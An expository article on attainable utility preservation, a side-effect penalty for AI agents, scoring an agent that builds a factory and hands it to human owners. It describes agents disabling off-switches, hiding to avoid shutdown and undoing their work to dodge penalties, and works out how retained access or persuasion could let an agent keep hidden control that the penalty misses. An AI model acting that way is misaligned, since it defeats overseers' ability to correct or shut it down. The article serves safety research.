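# How attainable utility preservation scores an asset that an AI hands to human owners

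## How attainable utility preservation scores an agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting an AI agent's side effects. The agent earns reward for its task but loses part of that reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of goals it hasn't been assigned. Alexander Turner proposed the method in the 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, then spent several years testing it with co-authors at Oregon State University and elsewhere.

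AUP is of interest partly because of how it treats power, which in this literature means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. AUP penalizes an agent for getting better at nearly everything. Suppose an AI system builds a factory, and a company takes ownership of it and decides what it makes from then on. Whether the AI has become more powerful by AUP's measure depends on what it could still do with a factory that other people control. This is because the formula has terms only for what the agent could achieve, and none for ownership or for what the factory is worth to the company.

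### States, rewards and Q-values

AUP comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads, sometimes partly by chance, to the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

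The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. It is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If γ is 0.9, the same stream adds up to only 10, so an agent with a low γ is short-sighted.

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Every reward function has its own Q-values, including functions the agent does not pursue. For those, the Q-value is what the agent would get if it dropped its task and pursued the other goal as well as possible. Turner calls this attainable utility. The 2018 essay compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

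### The penalty

The agent's ability to pursue other goals matters because designers get reward functions wrong. They write one, watch the agent mess something up, correct the function and try again. This works only if the agent hasn't already destroyed whatever the corrected goal requires. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes many possible goals harder to achieve, probably including the intended one. So an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals may well stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody can yet specify it.

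Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put this into three formulas. The designer supplies a reward function R for the task and a finite list of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that serve only to measure what the agent could achieve. The agent must also have a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Then, with i running over the auxiliary goals:

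PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY is the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of the absolute difference between how well the agent could do after the action and how well it could do after a step of doing nothing. The size of a reward function is arbitrary, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes the raw penalty ten times larger without changing the best way to pursue each goal. Dividing by SCALE cancels this increase, provided the auxiliary rewards are positive. A designer can also divide by the penalty of some mild action, such as making a single paperclip, which the 2018 essay used. λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for impact. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

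This example works through the arithmetic for a factory, using invented numbers and a γ of 0.996. Building the factory takes one step, and the site is available only for that step. In this first version, the agent keeps the factory.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable utility after the no-op | Attainable utility after building | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine parts produced | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Open ground on the site | 50 | 40 | −10 |
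| Battery kept charged | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The values 100 and 160 are the long-run totals of 0.4 and 0.64 reward per step. PENALTY is 60 + 10 + 0, or 70, and SCALE is 200. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 70/200, about 0.23, from its task reward. It therefore scores higher by building if the task reward for the finished building is 1, but higher by standing still if that reward is 0.2.

### Doing nothing as the point of comparison

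Attainable utility preservation compares an action with inaction rather than with some other action. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner said this was because an agent that does nothing usually stays able to do the right thing later, or at least loses that ability through no fault of its own. Turner did not think this was a complete answer. Some environments have no sensible way to do nothing, because every move closes off some options.

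"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as impact at every later step. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

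AUP uses a stepwise comparison to avoid this. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state. It is penalized once for the rescue and never for inaction, and whatever has already happened becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons. Turner and colleagues wanted this partly so that other agents in the environment, including people, could respond to what the agent had done without giving it a reason to undo their response.

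The stepwise comparison has a drawback. Filan raised an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna, in which an agent opens a door to leave a house and the wind will then break a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so shutting the door changes what the agent could achieve and the agent is penalized for it. Turner said on AXRP that he did not yet know how to keep the benefits of the stepwise comparison without this problem. The problem also matters for handovers, because an agent that builds an asset first and gives it away later makes two separate comparisons.

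A second difficulty is that the penalty can be too small when the agent could make the same gain a step later. Suppose people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. *Conservative Agency* gives the value of disabling the switch at once as 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. The value of waiting one step is γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next opportunity. The penalty is therefore 1, although the agent has in effect gained all of that goal's value. The remedy is to look further ahead with a model of the environment, comparing "disable, then do nothing for several steps" with "do nothing throughout". The agent is shut down in the second case, so the penalty reflects the full difference.

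The same reasoning explains why the site in the factory example had to be on offer for one step only. If the offer stayed open, an agent trying to produce machine parts could waste a step and build at the next one, for a total of 0.4 + 0.996 × 160, or 159.76. The change in that row of the table would fall from 60 to 0.24, and only the lost open ground would still add much to the penalty. Looking further ahead would not restore the larger change, because the agent could still build after any wait. This follows from the definition of a Q-value, not from an experiment, but it affects every calculation about factories, because a factory that the agent could have built at any time was already part of its attainable utility before construction began.

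### Why gains count as well as losses

Penalizing losses is easy to justify, since broken vases and wrecked machines are losses. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes only decreases in the agent's ability to reach other states. Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable seems odd at first, because nobody minds if it gets better at the goal they had in mind.

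Turner and colleagues use shutdown to show why the penalty should count gains as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead people to switch the agent off, then hiding somewhere in the factory raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, compared with being off. A losses-only penalty would not penalize hiding. The original AUP penalty, which counts absolute changes, would penalize it heavily. Turner's 2020 write-up of the experiments, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, likewise says that penalizing losses guards against the agent becoming less able to do the right thing, while penalizing gains guards against people becoming less able to make it do the right thing.

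An increase-only penalty, which counts gains and ignores losses, would penalize the factory builder for 60 units instead of 70. The gap is small here, but it grows once the agent gives the factory away, because the absolute-value penalty counts that loss too.

AUP measures the agent's abilities rather than the owner's. On AXRP, Filan objected to Turner that a robot breaking a vase matters because a person can no longer put the vase on a table, and that the robot's own loss of options seems irrelevant. Turner replied that the human's available actions are hard to specify, and that the robot's abilities are a workable substitute as long as people can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. He conceded that the robot's abilities can differ from the human's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. The 2018 essay had explicitly made the same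 substitution, on the grounds that measuring what humanity could attain was too complicated. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

When the agent breaks a vase, measuring its loss of ability instead of a person's seems harmless, since both lose much the same thing. But when the agent hands a factory to a human owner, the owner can gain a great deal while the agent gains little or nothing.

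### The gridworld experiments

*Conservative Agency* tested the method in five gridworlds, small board-like environments where the agent can take up to 20 steps, each time moving in one of four directions or staying put. Four give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. In Options, the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of. In Damage, a person paces across the route, and the agent can bump into them. In Correction, the agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches the goal. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it. The fifth, Offset, is the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, and gives a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase. The agent also lost 2 points on a score it never saw if it caused the side effect being tested.

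Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In his write-up, Turner calls these goals "nonsensical garbage". The default settings were 30 such goals, λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. A model-free version learned all its Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000, and compared acting with not acting over a single step. The full version had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues also ran variants with one design choice changed, along with relative reachability and an ordinary agent with no penalty.

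| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
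| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Model-free AUP disabled the off-switch because, as noted above, waiting and disabling look nearly the same over one step. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so all attainable utility drops to zero, PENALTY equals SCALE, and the reward for arriving is 1 − λ, which is negative. The losses-only variant disabled the switch because it penalizes only decreases in attainable utility, and staying on counts as an increase.

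Five random goals were enough to penalize the right side effect. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, it would have taken an enormous number. Turner told Filan that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for why five were enough, only the intuition that abilities go together (a dead agent can't do anything, and a faster one does most things better). The search for an explanation led to the theorems on power-seeking in the later chapters of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), which also includes the AUP formulas unchanged.

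Of the five environments, Interference comes closest to a delivery, because a pallet travels to a person and the agent has to let it arrive. Full AUP let it arrive, while the variant that compared everything with the starting state went out of its way to stop it. But the agent did not make or send the pallet, the person does nothing with it after receiving it, and the agent gives up nothing when it arrives. The result supports the claim that an agent using the stepwise comparison has no incentive to block a process already under way, which is narrower than a claim about ownership.

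### SafeLife

Results from gridworlds with a few dozen states are little evidence of how AUP performs in larger environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow, die or hold still according to simple rules. The levels are random and have billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and its side effects are measured by how much it disturbs green cells, which its reward function ignores.

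Random rewards for every state would have been infeasible to learn at that size. Instead, the agent took random actions for 100,000 steps while a small neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The penalty was λ times the average change in attainable utility, without division by SCALE, so λ values from this paper are not directly comparable to the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

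Results varied by task. In the task with random spawners of new cells, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In an easier task without spawners, it caused 27.8% of the ordinary agent's side effects. It still caused about three quarters of them on a third task and 63% on a fourth, where it also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding auxiliary goals did not help. Average reward was about 31 with one goal but 0.2 with eight, when the agent barely did its task.

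The paper states that it does "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent", and nobody in SafeLife could receive anything. Neither set of experiments therefore tested a change of ownership, so we have to work out how AUP treats one from the formulas. In 2021 Turner added a caution to *Attainable Utility Preservation*: when an agent physically handles nearby objects, its side effects show up in its own auxiliary values, but effects far away from it may not. A distant factory owned by other people seems like such an effect.

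### AUP in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers more often borrow parts of AUP than run it as published. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an adapted version as one of five terms in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. This agent cannot see the true state of the world, so the term measures changes in what the agent expects the auxiliary functions to be worth, given its beliefs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise comparison but penalizes only losses. That rule would penalize the agent in the factory example for losing the open ground but not for gaining the capacity to make parts.

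Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace its Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, so their version need not measure the agent's abilities. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, only cite AUP as one of the approaches that use inaction to measure impact. They contrast these approaches with their own no-agent baseline, which they use to judge whether an outcome is good or bad by human preferences. AUP's comparison with the no-op doesn't take those preferences into account, so a factory that leaves the agent with the same options gets the same score whether its owner is delighted with it or regrets it.

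## Choosing the auxiliary goals, the time horizon and the model of the owner

Most of the factory builder's penalty came from the machine parts row of the table. If the designer had left that goal off the list, PENALTY would have been 10 and SCALE 100, and the agent would have lost about 0.07 from its task reward instead of 0.23 for building the same factory. The choice of auxiliary goals can determine the score before the agent hands anything over. So can the time horizon for those goals and the designer's model of how the owner will behave.

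### Which goals to measure

In the gridworlds, every state had its own random reward. This spares the designer from deciding what matters, and it works well in a world with a few dozen states, where wedging a crate into a corner affects almost any goal.

A full description of a real factory, though, includes the position of every air molecule in it. If every such state has its own random reward, two states that differ by one molecule have unrelated rewards. A typical goal then mostly rewards some particular arrangement of air, and whether the factory runs makes little difference to that goal.

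A rough calculation from the definitions shows how little a new asset can add to attainable utility. Suppose the agent can go at once to any of N states and stay in the one with the highest reward. The best of N random rewards between 0 and 1 averages N/(N + 1). If the asset raises N from 9 to 19, the best reward rises from 0.9 to 0.95 per step, which adds 12.5 to attainable utility at γ = 0.996. If it raises N from one million to two million, it adds about 0.0001. If the agent can't stay in one state because the air keeps moving, it gets about 0.5 per step with or without the asset.

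The usual reply is that agents don't perceive molecules. If an agent's sensors can't tell two states apart, a reward computed from its observations is the same in both, so the irrelevant detail doesn't affect the reward. But some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room, so a designer can't simply make the sensors as coarse as possible.

Observation-based goals have a further problem when the asset belongs to someone else. A goal defined on camera images involves the factory only if the agent can get images that depend on it. In SafeLife, the agent saw a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself and could walk to whatever lay outside. An agent with no access to the owner's site can't do this, so its score could stay the same even if it had kept a way to direct production there. It might also satisfy many image-based goals by putting a screen in front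 of its camera, and a factory would then not help it achieve those goals.

How the designer turns observations into a reward also matters. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues compared their learned one-number summary of the agent's view with a random projection, which shrinks the view and then uses random weights to turn it into one number. The random projection removed 48% of the ordinary agent's side effects in the task with spawners but did little in the other three tasks. Summaries with more dimensions usually led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn.

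The remaining option is to define goals over outcomes that people would recognize, such as "the warehouse holds a thousand machine parts". Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, treat a goal as a set of states, any of which would count as success. They reject single states as goals because single states are too specific in a complex world and can split when someone refines the world model. If the refined model distinguishes factories with green doors from factories with blue ones, every single-state goal about a factory becomes two goals, although nothing in the world has changed. The set "a factory is running here" remains one goal and still covers the same outcomes.

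Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add a coverage rule, which requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal. They score each goal by the discounted probability of reaching it, which lies between 0 and 1, so no goal can outweigh the others just because its rewards are large. They want to measure and increase human power, which is not AUP's purpose, but AUP can use goals in the same format.

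Basing the auxiliary goals on recognizable outcomes requires someone to supply human concepts, which random rewards were meant to avoid. Readers debated this in the comments on Turner's (2019) *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. One worried that an agent would need to understand human values in detail before it could tell which changes were a big deal. Another replied that slightly wrong goals are dangerous when an agent maximizes them but probably tolerable when they are only used to calculate a penalty. Turner agreed with the reply and added that the approach Turner favoured would not need to learn human values at all.

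The reply is convincing for broken vases, because damage tends to be detectable with many slightly wrong auxiliary goals. It is weaker for a factory that someone else owns, because the agent may keep only a narrow advantage, such as priority on one product. A list of auxiliary goals would miss that advantage if none of them were close to that product.

Hand-picked lists can have the same gap. Nayebi gives a working off-switch and a preserved power supply as examples of auxiliary goals, though the proofs need no particular choice as long as the goals are diverse. Both are sensible things to protect, but neither would change much if the agent built a factory and kept a secret right to its output. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest a different source, the agent's own training history. An agent that has learned to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets already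 has Q-values for those three tasks, and could carry them into a more ambitious job as its auxiliary goals. An agent with Q-values for widgets would register a widget factory straight away. (The designer could also use the agent's current task as an auxiliary goal, which has consequences for the order of building and handing over.)

### How many goals to sample

Suppose a designer chooses recognizable outcomes as goals and draws them at random from a very large catalogue, 2% of which involves the factory. The chance that 30 sampled goals, the default number in the gridworlds, all miss the factory is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. So the agent would more often than not receive no penalty for gaining a factory. With 150 goals, the chance falls to 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.

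A larger sample of goals makes the penalty more reliable but doesn't, on average, make it larger. Suppose every goal has an attainable utility of 100 after the no-op, and the factory adds 60 to each goal that involves it and nothing to the rest. If one goal in 30 involves the factory, PENALTY/SCALE is 60/3,000, or 2%. If three in 150 do, it is 180/15,000, or 1.2%, which is also the average over all possible samples of either size. At 1.2%, with λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.008 from its task reward, far less than the 0.23 it lost under the hand-picked list. Raising λ to compensate would also raise the penalty for everything else the agent does.

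The calculation assumes that the factory helps with 2% of goals and is irrelevant to the others. That figure may be too low, because a factory can bring in money, electricity and tools, which are useful for goals that have nothing to do with its products. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes this broad usefulness as power. If the factory helped with 40% of the catalogue, there would be only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that it helped with none of five randomly chosen goals, which fits the finding that five goals were enough in the gridworlds.

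Handing the factory over probably moves it from the second case towards the first. While the agent controls the factory, it can sell the output and spend the money on anything. Once the owner has the money, the agent may keep only some specific use of the factory, and a small random sample of goals misses specific uses. A designer who expects a handover would do better to reserve part of the list for goals that involve the asset and draw the rest at random. This makes the list less neutral, and the designer has to know in advance which asset matters. Sampling more goals is a poor substitute when the agent has to learn Q-values for each one, since in SafeLife the agent barely did its task with eight.

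### How far ahead to look

The discount factor γ determines how much a slow route to a goal is worth. A route that takes 365 steps keeps about 23% of its value at γ = 0.996 (0.996³⁶⁵) and 96% at γ = 0.9999.

| Discount factor | Steps until a reward loses half its value | Value left after 365 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | almost none |
| 0.996 | about 173 | 23% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,930 | 96% |

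In the factory example, control of the factory raised the agent's production of machine parts from 0.4 to 0.64 per step, an increase of 60%. Suppose each step is a day and the agent could regain full use of the factory only after a year. At γ = 0.996, its attainable utility for machine parts would then be 14% higher than without the factory, and at γ = 0.9999 it would be 58% higher. An auditor who used γ = 0.996 might conclude that the handover had removed most of the agent's gain, when the handover had mostly delayed that gain.

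These figures depend on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.996, a reward loses half its value in under six months if a step is a day, but in under three hours if a step is a minute. The gridworld default was tuned for episodes of 20 steps, and an agent that uses it while acting every minute will give almost no weight to anything that happens next week. Choosing a horizon in days or years and calculating γ from it is safer.

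A handover seems to call for a long horizon, because companies make decisions slowly and an agent that has lost direct control is left mainly with slow ways to influence the asset, but there are practical reasons to keep the horizon shorter. In the Options gridworld, Turner and colleagues got the best results with a discount factor γ of about 0.996. Performance fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn its Q-values. Low values also did badly, because the agent's attainable utilities then depended so much on its immediate surroundings that ordinary movement incurred a substantial penalty.

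*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, by Lefebvre and Durand, treats the choice of horizon as a trade-off between bias and variance. A short horizon gives biased values because it neglects later consequences, while a long one gives values that vary more with the data the agent has seen. The results support the idea that a shorter horizon can be better, especially when the agent sees only part of its environment, as an agent dealing with a company does. But the paper is about how well an agent plans. A planner may gain by ignoring consequences it can't estimate well, whereas an auditor who ignores slow routes will underestimate what the agent has kept.

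So it may be better to use separate discount factors for the task and the auxiliary goals, although the published experiments used one value for both. Computing the penalty at several discount factors would be better still. If the penalty is small at 0.996 and large at 0.9999, the agent has probably kept a slow way to get the asset back.

### The owner as part of the environment

AUP has no separate place for other people. Anything an owner does has to go into the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the owner takes action b in state s. The agent's Q-value for auxiliary goal i can then be written as:

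Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ_b π(b | s) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · Vᵢ(s′)

P is the probability of reaching state s′ when the agent does a and the owner does b, and Vᵢ(s′) is the best the agent can do for goal i from s′. This is the ordinary definition with the owner's behavior written out. Every Q-value in the penalty, including those for the no-op, depends on a prediction of what the owner will do.

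Vᵢ also assumes optimal play, so the agent chooses its actions as if it knew exactly how the owner tends to respond. If the owner approves any request that arrives late on a Friday, the agent's attainable utility includes the value of asking then.

### Harris and Suo's experiments

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo worked out what happens to power when a human and an AI share an environment and the AI learns much faster. Their procedure has three stages:

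1. The human learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions, while the AI moves at random.
2. Harris and Suo freeze those human policies, and the AI learns the best response to each of them for its own reward functions.
3. They calculate how well the human and the AI each do from every state, averaged over the sampled pairs of reward functions.

They call the result POWER, adapting a measure that Turner and others had defined for a single agent:

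POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the discounted reward from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for simply starting in s, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. POWER is close to what AUP measures, except that a gain on one goal and an equal loss on another cancel out in POWER, while AUP's absolute-change penalty counts both.

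Holding the human's policy fixed avoids the problem of multiple equilibria. If both sides kept adjusting to each other, the natural place to measure them would be an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing policy alone. There are often several, so the measure would have no single value.

The simplest environment was a 3×3 grid. Each player could stand on any of the nine squares, and both could share a square, which gives 81 joint states. When the human and the AI always had identical reward functions, their POWER was identical in every state, as it mathematically must be. The human had more POWER when the AI had more options. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with their positions swapped (0.914).

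With independent reward functions, states that gave the human more POWER tended to give the AI less (a correlation of about −0.5), even though neither could block the other's way or had any reason to want the other to fail. The human had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases and found that the negative relation disappeared only when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2. That threshold depends heavily on how they mixed the cases.

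The AI's POWER, on the other hand, barely depended on where the human stood. Harris and Suo's explanation is that the AI could exploit the frozen human almost perfectly from anywhere. The result therefore gives little support for handovers, because an owner who never changes their habits, all of which the agent knows, is a poor model of a company that has just acquired a factory.

A larger experiment connects the model of the human with the time horizon. Harris and Suo used a maze of 31 squares, with 961 joint states, and then added a rule that the human and the AI couldn't occupy the same square. The rule made their interests less opposed when both were very short-sighted (γ = 0.01), because each lost options by standing next to the other. It made their interests more opposed when both were far-sighted, and the AI then had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.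 To the researchers' surprise, this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they raised γ, so an auditor using a γ just below that point would have found no sign of it.

Harris and Suo call their evidence anecdotal, and nobody in their grids owns or transfers anything. In early tests, they also noticed that the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. The human ended up easier to exploit when the AI followed a fixed routine at that stage instead of moving at random.

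### An owner who learns

A model in which the owner never changes is easy to compute, and two auditors who use the same model will get the same answer. But real owners learn, and whether they come to trust the agent more or less can matter more than where they start. Suppose a new owner grants one in ten of the agent's requests for the factory's capacity. Full use of the factory was worth 60 for the agent's machine-parts goal, so if the owner never changes, the agent keeps 6 of that value. If the owner grows suspicious and refuses everything after 50 steps, the agent keeps about 1. If the owner comes to trust the agent and grants half of its requests after 100 steps, the agent keeps about 22.

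| Owner | Gain kept at γ = 0.996 | Gain kept at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants one request in ten forever | 6% | 6% |
| Refuses everything after 50 steps | 1% | 0.03% |
| Grants half after 100 steps | 22% | 30% |

The percentages are relative to the agent's attainable utility for machine parts without the factory. A longer horizon widens the gap between the suspicious owner and the trusting one, because more of the value comes after the owner has changed. Modeling the owner as frozen overstates what the agent could get from someone who becomes wary and understates what it could get from someone it can win over, so it isn't a worst case.

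If the owner learns freely, the proof in *Conservative Agency* that the agent's Q-values converge no longer applies, because it assumes an environment with fixed rules, and an owner who changes policy during training changes those rules. Heitzig and Potham (2026) offer a workable compromise. Their humans react to what the robot has done so far, because its past behaviour has helped to shape the current state, but they don't calculate a best response to its policy, which they can't see. For the factory, the state would include the owner's record of dealings with the agent, and a fixed rule would determine how that record affects the owner's next decision. The owner can then become wary or trusting without the rules changing. The drawback is a much larger set of states, since the same factory counts as a different state for every history the owner might remember.

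In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model the humans in more detail. Each person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, with fixed beliefs about what other people will do. Each person also plans cautiously, as if the robot will take the worst action that its earlier commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this caution to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. An auditor who used the same assumption would be modelling an unusually guarded owner, and would probably underestimate how much the agent had kept.

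For a handover, the best default model of the owner seems to be one with a memory and a fixed rule for using it, with a more trusting version as a check. The auditor should use the same model after the no-op as after the agent's action, because otherwise part of the penalty would come from the change of model. The rule should also cover how the owner responds to persuasion, since attainable utility includes whatever the agent could talk the owner into.

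## What the score registers when a factory belongs to someone else

A designer who fixes the auxiliary goals, the time horizon and the model of the owner can calculate how AUP scores an agent that builds a factory for someone else. The earlier three-goal table is too small for this, because one row accounted for nearly all of the score. This example uses ten goals, which are still few enough to add up by hand. The numbers are invented, and the results are derived from the published formulas, not from experiments.

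### Ten goals and one factory

Without the factory, the agent can attain 0.40 on each of its ten auxiliary goals. These figures are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step between 0 and 1. The conversion shrinks PENALTY and SCALE by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The agent has one chance to build the factory, and loses that chance if it does nothing for one step. If it builds and keeps the factory, its attainable utility rises to 0.70 for five goals and stays at 0.40 for the other five.

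PENALTY = 5 × 0.30 = 1.5

SCALE = 10 × 0.40 = 4.0

PENALTY / SCALE = 0.375

With λ at 0.67, the penalty takes about 0.25 off the agent's task reward. It is this large because the factory helps with half the goals on the list. Helping with that many is realistic if the agent can spend the factory's income on many different things, or if the designer has chosen goals that involve factories.

### Ownership has no term of its own

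Suppose the agent builds the same factory on a company's land, with the company's materials, and the company controls it from the first step. The agent has no login, no influence over the managers and no way to buy what the factory makes. The factory affects none of the outcomes that the ten goals reward. The agent can attain 0.40 on every goal whether or not it builds the factory, so the penalty is zero.

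To see why, write each state as a pair (x, f), where f describes the factory and x describes everything else. If the rewards depend only on x, and x changes in the same way whatever f is, then the best the agent can do for any goal also depends only on x. Building changes f and leaves x alone, so Qᵢ(s, build) equals Qᵢ(s, no-op) for every goal. (This ignores any time or materials the agent uses up by building.)

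Legal ownership affects the score only by changing what happens when the agent tries to do something. If the company holds the deed but the agent has the only working password, and nobody can stop the agent from using it, the ratio is 0.375, just as if the agent owned the factory. The ratio is zero if the agent holds the deed but the company has changed the locks and no court will intervene.

Because the owner is part of the environment, a manager who refuses a request lowers the agent's attainable utility in the same way as a machine that jams. Turner acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the stepwise comparison does not distinguish people objecting to the agent's actions from wind blowing in through an open door.

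### What a remaining channel is worth

Few real transfers cut every link. A channel is a route by which the agent could still use an asset it doesn't own to serve an auxiliary goal, such as leftover access, persuasion or purchase. One formula gives a first estimate of what any channel adds to the agent's attainable utility for a goal:

gain per goal = max(0, p · γᵏ · g − cost)

Here p is the chance that the channel works, k is the number of steps before it does, and g is the gain from full use of the factory, which is 0.30 for the five goals it helps. The cost is whatever the agent gives up by trying, in the same per-step units. The formula takes the maximum with zero because attainable utility is calculated for the best available plan, and an agent pursuing a goal would ignore a channel whose cost exceeded its return.

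Suppose a channel works half the time, takes 100 steps and using it subtracts 0.02 from the return. At γ = 0.996, the gain is 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.30 − 0.02, or about 0.08 per goal. If the channel works only 5% of the time, the expected return before the subtraction is about 0.01, which is less than 0.02, so the gain is zero.

| Who controls the factory | Gain on each of five goals | PENALTY / SCALE | Loss of task reward |
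|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| The owner, with the 50% channel open | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The owner, with the 5% channel open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The owner, with no channel open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent doesn't have to use the channel, or intend to, for the penalty to apply.

For simplicity, the formula allows only one attempt, which either succeeds completely or leaves the agent where it was, minus the cost. It also assumes that success gives the agent full, permanent use of the factory. A channel that gave the agent a tenth of the capacity would have a g of about 0.03, if the gain were proportional to capacity. One that gave it full use for only 100 steps would be worth about a third as much as permanent use, because the first 100 steps carry about a third of the total discounted reward at γ = 0.996.

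If an attempt takes ten steps in which the agent would otherwise have earned 0.40 per step, the agent gives up about 4 in total, which is only about 0.016 in the formula's per-step units. Over a long horizon, what the agent gives up during a short attempt is small compared with what it would gain from permanent use of a factory.

The values of separate channels also can't simply be added. Two independent channels that each work half the time give the agent a 75% chance of success if it can try both, and no combination of them can be worth more than the 0.30 from full use. If the owner remembers past requests, p would change after each attempt. Each goal also needs its own p if a channel serves some goals but not others. For example, a manager might agree to make wheelchair parts but refuse to make weapon parts.

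### Spillover from the owner's ordinary production

The owner's ordinary use of the factory can change the agent's attainable utility even if the agent has no influence over it. This change, called spillover here, is an exception to the idea that only channels matter.

Suppose the company makes bicycles. Two of the auxiliary goals reward local cycling and local employment, and both rise from 0.40 to 0.45. Two others reward quiet streets and clean river water, and both fall from 0.40 to 0.35. The average change is zero, but the absolute-change penalty adds up the sizes of all four changes, so PENALTY is 4 × 0.05, or 0.20, and the ratio is 0.05. The agent loses about 0.03 from its task reward because of what the company does with its own factory. An increase-only penalty would count only the two gains, halving the ratio to 0.025.

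In the notation above, the rewards now depend on f as well as x. If the two effects add, the agent's attainable utility is Uᵢ(x) + Wᵢ(f), where Wᵢ(f) is the reward the factory produces for goal i under the owner's management. Building the factory changes Wᵢ, but the agent's best plan for goal i stays the same.

If the company happens to make exactly what one of the goals rewards, spillover could raise that goal by the full 0.30, as if the agent were running the factory. Spillover is much less likely to match the gains that control brings across all the goals. Suppose one goal rewards making as many bicycles as possible and another rewards making as many beds as possible. If the agent controls the factory, both goals rise, because attainable utility measures what the agent would get if it pursued each goal separately. The company can't devote the whole factory to both, so its ordinary production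 can't give both goals the full gain. Large increases on goals that compete for the same machines therefore suggest that the agent has kept some control.

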